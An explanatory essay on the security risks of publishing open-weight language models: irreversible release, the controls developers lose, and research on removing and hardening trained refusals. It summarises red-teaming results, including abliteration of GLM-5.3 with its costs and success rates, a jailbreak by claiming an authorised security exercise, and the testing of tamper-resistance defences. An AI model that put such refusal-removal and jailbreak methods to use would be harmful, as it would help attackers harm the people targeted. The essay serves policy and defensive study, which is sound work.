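# Open-weight language models as a security concern

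## What is an open-weight model, and why is publishing one a security question?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it learns during training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. The weights of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers that the developer or its hosting partners control, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests over the internet.

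Publishing a model's weights is a security question mainly because nobody can reverse it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as coming "with no undo button". People can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely, whatever the developer later learns about the model.

### One model, from download to derivative

In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Each weight is a number, commonly stored in two bytes, so the model takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. People usually download such models from the website of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts models for anyone who wants to publish them.

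The file does nothing without a separate program, which loads the weights into memory and splits the user's request into tokens (words or pieces of words). The program turns each token into a row of numbers and combines those rows with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps requires contact with Alibaba. Running a model this way, on hardware the user owns or rents, is called self-hosting.

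Altering the model means altering the numbers. The most common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. The training program shows the model an example, measures how far its prediction was from the right answer, and calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have shrunk the error. Then it takes a small step in that direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

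A law firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own contracts, and the model will then draft in the house style. Training a large model from scratch takes enormous computing resources, but fine-tuning a finished one takes very little, so many people can do it.

Developers call the result a derivative, and compressing a model is another way to make one. On 24 November 2026, PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, a version of Alibaba's model compressed to 5.9 gigabytes, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される*, a Japanese news item. That is less than two bits for each of its 27 billion weights, compared with sixteen in the two-byte format. The compressed model trails the original on tests of agent work, in which a model operates other software by itself, but it can still do such work. In one published demonstration,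 it made 180 calls to software tools without an internet connection, during which it traced a bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

Alibaba had no part in that and did not need to approve it. People have made more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen models, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Most were made for ordinary reasons, such as changing a model's size, language or subject, but some were made to stop a model from refusing requests. Users call models altered to stop refusals "abliterated", and a search for that word on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

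### Why open weights are not open source

Companies and journalists often call all of these models "open source", but they disagree on what the phrase means. CBS News uses it for models whose source code is public. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* uses it more strictly, for models whose weights, source code and full training data are all public. Most models in this field don't meet the stricter definition, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code. Özcan and colleagues therefore prefer "open-weight", and they note that outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch without the data and the code.

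Another difference, more important for security, is that people write source code to be readable. A programmer who suspects that an application is sending passwords to a stranger can search the code for the lines that open a network connection. A weight file has no such lines, only billions of numbers. A reviewer learns nothing from looking at one of them, because the model's response to a request depends on an enormous number of weights together. Reviewers mostly have to find out what a model does by running it, and they can try only a tiny part of the inputs it might receive.

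An experienced programmer can inspect a suspicious line of code and explain it, but no one can yet do that reliably for a large model's weights. This weakens a familiar argument for openness. Cybernews reported that Mazin Gilbert, executive director of the Agentic AI Foundation, told an audience in Lisbon that everyone can see the vulnerabilities of open models and that this lets people fix them. He is right about the software around a model, and outsiders can test published weights more freely than closed ones.

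### Llama, the leak and Meta's change of course

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and academic groups released models of their own before Meta's Llama series made the practice common among large developers. The first Llama was also the earliest clear example of a developer losing control of a model's weights.

Meta announced that model in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through a file-sharing network that has no central server to switch off. Meta sent takedown notices over some of the copies, to little effect. The leak involved no break-in or technical failure. Meta had given the weights to many people, and only one of them had to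 break the terms for the files to become public.

Meta deliberately published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, came out in July 2024 and was close to the best closed models of the time. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many of the people who had waited for it. Özcan and colleagues say that Meta released it without any public assessment against the company's own safety framework.

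A year later Meta, the company most closely associated with open weights, changed course. In April 2026 it introduced its new main model, Muse Spark (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026), and kept the weights closed. In August it returned to open release with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion weights. Users had downloaded it 1.25 million times by the end of November, according to 凤凰网.

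### Who publishes the strongest models now

Chinese developers have taken the lead in open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had published its weights on 4 November. Kimi scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

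Three other Chinese developers belong in the same group:

- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks, the same share as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the best model 74%.
- DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a free model that rivalled closed American ones at a much lower running cost. Its V4.1 Flash is now among the most heavily used models anywhere.
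- Alibaba publishes the Qwen family, which overtook Llama in total downloads in late 2025, as Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?* noted. Qwen models are the usual starting point for people who want to build a derivative.

A company that publishes some models can still withhold later ones. Meta and Alibaba both publish some models and withhold others. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* lists it among the models that nobody can download.

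Europe's main open-weight developer is Mistral, a French company that releases both open and proprietary models. It markets itself to European firms and public bodies as an alternative to American services, partly by appealing to European data protection and AI law. American companies have been trying to catch up. Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection all released models that attracted users in the autumn of 2026. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, which Raschka ranks first among American open-weight models with a score of 323.

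A developer may have several reasons to give away such an expensive model. In an interview in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, said that no American company of Amazon's reputation was offering such a model and that Amazon had "decided to plug that hole". Amazon also rents out computers and makes chips, and every customer who wants to run Ergo needs both. The web version of CFG's *Beyond the binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, lists this motive among others, noting that a free model can raise demand for whatever else its developer sells. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal testing misses.

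### How many people use them, and why

Hugging Face now hosts more than 3 million public models, including small experiments that hardly anyone opens. Its spring 2026 report attributed 41% of downloads to Chinese models, more than to American ones, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on a Chinese financial site. An earlier study by MIT and Hugging Face, cited by Clubic, also put China ahead, but by only 17.1% to 15.86% over one year. China's two figures come from different studies and periods, so the difference between them is not a growth rate.

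Actual use is harder to measure. One measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models and counts the tokens. It handled 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, including 100 trillion for a single DeepSeek model, according to etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). Models from Tencent and Z.ai also ranked in the top four. A tracker cited by CNBC put Chinese laboratories at 73% of OpenRouter's tokens and American ones at 19% in the latest week to 3 December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

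Those shares are not a reliable guide to the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who watch prices and can switch models easily. Its totals also do not separate open-weight models from closed ones. However, UA.News also cites figures from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, showing that American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. The likely explanation is that the general public still mostly uses closed American products, while developers send a large and growing part of their automated work to Chinese models. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026.

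None of these counts include self-hosted use. A download adds one to the counter whether the model then runs once on a student's laptop or all day for ten thousand employees, and copies passed between users are not counted at all. The developer of a closed model has records of who sent what, but there is no central record of how many self-hosted models are running or what they are used for.

Companies most readily cite cost as their reason for using open-weight models. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. The figure is Revolut's own, but the test results make a large saving plausible. On the DeepSWE tasks, where GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored one percentage point apart, the average task cost $3.99 with GLM-5.3 and $13.41 with Claude Fable 5. But on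 a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%.

"Free" also needs a qualification, because the largest models take a lot of memory to run. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 1,100 gigabytes, nearly two hundred times the size of PrismML's compressed Qwen. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* pointed out that Amazon has not said what hardware the model needs, so the cost of self-hosting it is unclear. Many customers will instead rent the largest open-weight models from a hosting company, which can keep logs and apply filters much as the developer of a closed model would. No outside company sees how a model is used when people run it on their own hardware, which they can do with smaller models or, if they are well equipped, with large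 ones.

Privacy is a second attraction, because a company that hosts a model itself does not have to trust an outside provider with its code and documents. Control also matters, especially to firms whose product depends on a model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that these firms will not want to hand their core capability to a service they cannot control. In parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America, American services are hard to use at all, because they require a credit card and a connection to servers in the United States, and export rules shut some countries out altogether.

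Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. Developers of closed models retire old versions on a schedule, and Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5.2 available only until 9 November 2027. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model for a particular task can keep that exact version for as long as its hardware lasts. Because users hold their own copies, the developer cannot withdraw a version that proves dangerous.

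### Misuse of the model, and the safety of those who run it

Open-weight models put two very different groups of people at risk. The first is people who could be attacked with a model they never chose and may not know exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is concerned about this risk. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that his company had never sought a ban. He objects to powerful ones because others could use them for cyber or biological attacks, and because they lack safeguards and cannot be recalled, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. His critics pointed out that he also sells a closed competitor. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not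 to prohibit open weights. They too accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks". The two camps disagree about how much a published model adds to what attackers could already do, and whether defenders gain more from it than attackers.

The other group is the people who download the model and build it into their own software. They rely on a file they cannot read, from a developer they may know little about, and often in a version that a third party has altered. They also take over security work that a closed provider would have done. Although Gilbert supports open models, he holds the business that deploys the system responsible for that work.

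Showing that a model is safe for one group does not show that it is safe for the other. A model that refuses every criminal request may still endanger the company that installed it if it contains a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input is present. An attacker may also find a model very useful even when the file is exactly what its developer published.

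## What can a developer no longer do once the weights are public?

A company that offers a model as a service can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals become part of the weights. It can also put controls around the model. Every request and answer passes through the company's computers, so the company can check both and decide whom to serve.

Anyone who downloads a model gets its trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but not the other controls, which run on the developer's computers.

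| Control | On the developer's service | On a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer decides who gets an account and can ask for proof of identity | Some download pages ask for a name, but anyone can pass the file on |
| Monitoring | The developer keeps records of requests and looks for misuse | The developer receives no records |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs check requests and answers, and block some of them | The user decides whether to install any |
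| Account bans | The developer cuts off users who break the rules | There is no account to close |
| Updated safeguards | The developer makes one change, and it covers every user | Users keep the old version until they choose to replace it |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies go on working |

These controls still apply to people who use the developer's service after the weights are published. Z.ai can guard its own hosted version of GLM, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out, but its protections end when someone runs the weights elsewhere. The controls are then in effect optional, and the people with the most reason to avoid them are the ones Z.ai would most want to stop.

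### Knowing who is using the model

Identity checks matter most when a defender and an attacker would ask for the same thing. A security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in a web browser, and the wording won't show which one is asking. Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in critical software.

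A developer can choose when to publish a model's weights but cannot control who gets them. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for another two weeks to finish its safety testing. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could not reserve the model for defenders.

Developers use monitoring to find the accounts they need to ban. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because it was able to see the requests and connect them to accounts. If the same people had used a self-hosted model, its developer would probably never have known.

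Records also help a company learn how attackers work. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) described a year of Anthropic's investigations into people who used AI for cyberattacks. They sorted the attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and looked for signs of which users posed the greatest risk. The developer of an open-weight model can study its own service in the same way but has to rely on police, victims or security firms for evidence about self-hosted copies.

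### Filters, updates and switching a model off

A filter is often a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels text as acceptable or not. It can catch a harmful answer even when a user has tricked the main model into writing one. Developers can also add filters as they discover new dangers. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) described tests in which models did some military and intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce human experts. The company cited those results as a reason for measures on its own platform, including a new classifier.

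People who self-host can install filters too. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank with a customer chatbot may well want it. But whoever runs a self-hosted model decides whether to use a filter, and someone looking for help with a crime will leave it out.

The bluntest control a developer loses is the ability to withdraw a model. During 2026 the US government issued a directive that restricted foreign nationals' access to some of Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic could not keep those models running for American users alone, so it disabled them for everyone. The company thought the order rested on a misunderstanding and was trying to restore access, but customers who had done nothing wrong had still lost the models. No government or developer could have shut down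 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the same way, because anyone could download it and run it themselves under a licence that also permits fine-tuning.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

If Z.ai discovered a serious danger in GLM-5.3 and deleted the files from its Hugging Face page, new users could still look for a mirror (a copy on another website) or ask somebody who already had the files. Companies that had downloaded the model would still have it on their own servers, including servers with no internet connection. Z.ai has no list of these copies and no way to reach them.

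A developer trying to withdraw a model would also have to deal with derivatives that other people have published under other names. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models and another 7% to models altered at least twice. Hugging Face could remove every derivative it identified, but someone who had downloaded one could upload it again.

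Software companies have a similar problem, since many people run outdated programs for years. Even so, security patches often work well, because many programs check for updates automatically and users have a good reason to install them. A flaw in a browser, for example, puts the user's own computer at risk.

Releasing a corrected version does little to fix a dangerous open-weight model. A weight file has no built-in way to check for updates and, more importantly, the person who has it may not want the correction. If GLM-5.3 gives attackers too much help, their victims are the ones in danger, and the attackers have a reason to keep the old version. Z.ai could publish a safer model and honest users might switch to it, but attackers wouldn't have to.

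The correction wouldn't spread to derivatives either. A company that had fine-tuned the old model on its own documents would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one and retest the result. Many companies would put that off, especially if the danger was to someone else.

### What Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 found

Trained refusals are the only protection that comes with the download, and anyone who has the weights can change the ones that make the model refuse. Researchers are trying to make refusals harder to remove, but in September 2026 Anthropic showed that it could cheaply remove them from GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time.

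Fasano and colleagues tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated attacks. Telling the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Another technique, which Anthropic's service doesn't allow its customers to use, worked 92% of the time. Using an abliterated version that Anthropic had made itself worked 100% of the time. Anthropic ran each test 50 times, according to Vonk. The figures apply to those test conditions, and ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* warned against taking them to mean that every attempt to bypass the model's safeguards will succeed.

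Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours, costing roughly $4,400, to make the abliterated version of GLM-5.3, which was altered to remove refusals. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. ITmedia reported that the altered version refused about 3% on the JailbreakBench test, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. It did as well as the original on science questions, and its scores on some tests of cyber skill fell by only a few per cent.

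Anthropic estimated in a footnote that an experienced team would need only about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200, according to Vonk. Press accounts differ on which model the $4,400 paid for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* links it to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, while ITmedia and Vonk link it to GLM-5.3 itself. If Tom's Hardware is right, the full-sized model probably cost more. Tom's Hardware also gives a single refusal rate of 6% for the altered GLM-5.3, which matches the average of the three results above, and 14% for the altered Flash.

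Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so it had a commercial interest in the result. But others had already done much the same thing. Kumari (2026) noted in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers published altered versions within days of the model's release. These versions began to undo Z.ai's final safety work, which had taken two weeks.

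Tom's Hardware made a better objection, that running the altered model is expensive. It estimated that renting the eight powerful chips needed would cost about $30 an hour. At 100 tokens a second, producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That would deter most amateurs, though perhaps not a criminal gang that hopes to collect a large ransom. The estimate is also high, because a cluster that size can usually produce far more than 100 tokens a second in total by handling many requests at once.

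Attackers can also share the cost of removing a model's refusals, because only one person has to do it and everyone else can download the result. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts a black market in which criminals rent access to powerful open-weight models, as they already do with other attack tools. Such a market would remove the need for each attacker to own or rent the hardware.

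Some attackers may not need an altered model. The non-profit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks in its tests, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. The security firm Irregular also saw no refusals when it gave GLM-5.3 offensive tasks, The Straits Times reported (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). The 90% refusal rate that Anthropic measured before it altered the model was probably higher because Anthropic's requests were openly harmful, while the cyber tasks looked more like ordinary security work.

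Trained refusals are a weak defence against anyone with a few thousand dollars or the patience to search for an altered copy of an open-weight model. They still stop people who ask an unaltered model for something plainly criminal and give up after a refusal, and they keep a business's chatbot from giving customers dangerous advice. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless", which goes a little too far.

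### How many altered models there are

The search for "abliterated" that returned more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face missed those with other names. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely, using dozens of terms in several languages and checking everything published by 15 prolific makers of such models. This produced 17,727 candidates, of which a language model classified 12,360 as related to removing safeguards.

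Researchers found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face. They also found 8,889 other pages, mostly compressed copies and mixtures of existing models, along with some collections of training data. These make removal harder, because even if Hugging Face deleted all the originals, people could still get much the same models from thousands of other pages. The researchers also found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, that used or recommended an uncensored model.

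These are counts of pages, and several pages can hold the same weights in different formats. The pages make up less than half a percent of the site's more than 3 million public models. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version". This may be close to true of the well-known models, but it can't be true of all of them, because there are only 3,471 originals among millions of models.

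Many people download these models for legal purposes, including security testing. Criminals also use them as the back end of malicious services, according to earlier research cited in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). That paper traced how models were related to one another to find the uncensored ones, which were hard to identify among so many others. Counts that rely on names and labels are therefore likely to be too low.

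### Closed models fail too, but their developers can respond

Private weights don't guarantee that safeguards will work. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different subjects, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported. Anthropic says that the three techniques it used on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude, but Anthropic's customers can't attempt two of them, since its service blocks one and the other requires the weights. The result shows that limiting access works, but is weaker evidence of how well Anthropic trained Claude to refuse.

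Closed weights can also be leaked or stolen. Meta lost control of the first Llama after sharing it only with approved researchers. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an unreleased Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. If someone stole the weights of Claude, Anthropic would lose every control in the table over the stolen copy, just as if it had published them. The only difference would be that fewer people had the file, and that might soon change if the thief shared it.

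While the weights stay private, a developer can fix a failure for every user. When Far.ai reports a jailbreak, xAI or Google can change a filter or retrain the model. Hundreds of jailbreaks suggest that this is a constant struggle, but the developer can at least stop each one from working. Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous information, including bomb-making instructions, and then told the company. It had received no answer when CBS News published its report. A quick fix would have protected Moonshot's own service, but anyone who had already downloaded Kimi 2.6 could have kept using the same jailbreak.

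Even with a closed model, a developer's ability to respond to misuse after it happens is limited. Anthropic can't ban a user whose misuse it hasn't noticed, and it can't take back an answer that someone has already saved. A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For an attacker who can afford to run one of them, losing access to the best closed model may set their capabilities back by only a few months.

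## Can protections be built into the weights or into the release?

Protections meant to last must be in place before the weights are published. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist alteration, test how dangerous an altered copy could become, or let a small group use the model before everyone can download it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* identifies filtering training data and testing with full access to the weights as two of the most important measures.

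### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Teaching a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals gets the knowledge. If a developer instead filters documents on a dangerous subject out of the data before training starts, the model never learns the subject, and an attacker has to teach it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text linked to dangerous biology out of training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and were kept. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, while the milder version used a small language model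 to check some of them and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers measured the effect with public test questions on harmless subjects close to bioweapons. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models scored about as low as guessing would, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand.

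Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning, which businesses do often. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the filtered models showed no more knowledge of dangerous topics than before.

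In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per GPU hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. They think good training material would be the larger expense, since the public collection they drew on had cost more than $200,000 to make. But in the later paper *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear how much a shortage of material would hold an attacker back.

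Filtering has a more basic weakness, because a model can use information it never learned. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence the researchers tested failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Someone who can find the right passage needs the model less, so this failure matters most when the material is harder to understand than to find.

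These models were also small, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than others of their size. Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with the size of the model, but their largest had 1.8 billion weights, compared with roughly 750 billion in GLM-5.3.

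Filtering out only part of the training data on a subject achieves little. OpenAI used about half the usual amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. A model evidently learns most of what it would from a very large collection when it is trained on only half of it.

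### Why filtering suits hacking poorly

Skill at hacking is much harder to separate from the rest of what a coding model learns than knowledge of a particular virus, which comes from a fairly small and recognisable set of documents. For example, a programmer has to know what happens when a user's text is too long for the memory set aside for it, and attackers have exploited failures to check the length for decades. If a developer removed every explanation of this flaw from the training data, the model would write less secure code and could not help anyone find the flaw. Casper and colleagues list attack and defence in cybersecurity as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering training data can work.

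*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes changing the training data as an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, such as how to create cyberattacks, but warns that the experiments are expensive and slow. The approach may be effective for written instructions, but a capable model can work out an attack without having read instructions for it.

Filtering the training documents would not have kept GLM-5.3 from getting better at exploiting software flaws, because it learned that skill through practice. Z.ai kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model practised tasks in simulated workspaces and received rewards for success. Z.ai meant to make it better at finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended. Its score on ExploitBench,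 a test of attacks on hardened software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai could have left out the security exercises, but a model that practises long programming tasks would probably still improve at some of the same skills.

During an attack, the attacker also gives the model much of the information it needs. A model searching for a flaw in a program can read the program's code, just as the filtered biology models could read a passage containing the answer.

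Some researchers are trying to confine a dangerous subject to one part of the model. During training, they direct what the model learns from selected documents into a small group of weights, which they can remove before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this produces two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. That would suit cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skills as attackers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) separates four subjects this way, including cybersecurity, in models of 800 million weights. But its cybersecurity material consists of academic papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, so removing what a model learned from them can leave the programming skill it needs for an attack.

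### Training a model to resist alteration

Instead of keeping a model ignorant, a developer can try to make its safeguards hard to remove. The aim is a model that stays useful as published and remains unhelpful for harmful purposes after an attacker has fine-tuned it. A simple way to write this is:

score = U(w) − k × H(w′)

Here w is the published weights, and w′ is those weights after the attacker's most effective fine-tuning. U measures how well the model does useful work, and H measures how much harmful help the altered version gives. The number k sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the score.

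A method called TAR trains a model to resist harmful fine-tuning by simulating attacks. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for a few steps and measures how harmful it has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack will be less effective, while checking that the model can still do ordinary tasks. However, the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and an attacker can later choose a different one.

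*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of this kind of defence so far. It applied nine kinds of alteration to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each combination, a program searched through 40 settings for the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. The limit was included because a model that agrees to everything but gives wrong answers is of little use to an attacker. After alteration, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests.

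TAR did best among the five defended models, lowering the worst result by 0.12. But it also cut the model's general score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because the model no longer gave answers in the requested form. Two other defences pushed the general scores of Llama models below 10%, and those models still gave harmful help after an attack.

Some defences stop weak attacks. A defence called Booster lowered one Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 after an attack of at most 64 steps in which 2% of the examples were harmful. After a full-strength attack, the score was still 0.82 or higher. Booster might therefore help a company that damages its model's safeguards by accident, but it would not stop someone who set out to remove them.

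The inventors of these defences often report much better results than outside testers do. Casper and colleagues found that inventors commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, whereas the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute says that attackers can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples. The results probably differ because inventors test their defences against attacks similar to those they designed them for, while outsiders change the settings until an attack works.

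Most of the models in TamperBench had 8 billion weights or fewer, but larger size didn't seem to help. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples. TamperBench tested only whether models kept refusing, so its results aren't evidence against data filtering.

Protecting refusals would do little to prevent cyberattacks, even if it worked. The original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's cyber tests, and outside testers saw no refusals when they gave GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 offensive tasks. A developer would instead have to suppress the model's skill at attacking software. In the formula, H would measure that skill, and U would include skill at writing and repairing software. Training that lowered one skill would tend to lower the other, which is the same difficulty as with filtering.

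### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that can't prevent people from altering a model can still find out how dangerous an altered version would be. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made the most dangerous versions it could, kept them private and measured what they could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High", the level at which OpenAI expects a model to add significantly to the risk of severe harm. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

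Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The team first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions.

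They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below High. For biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the others. It usually scored highest among the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of the other three scored close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish.

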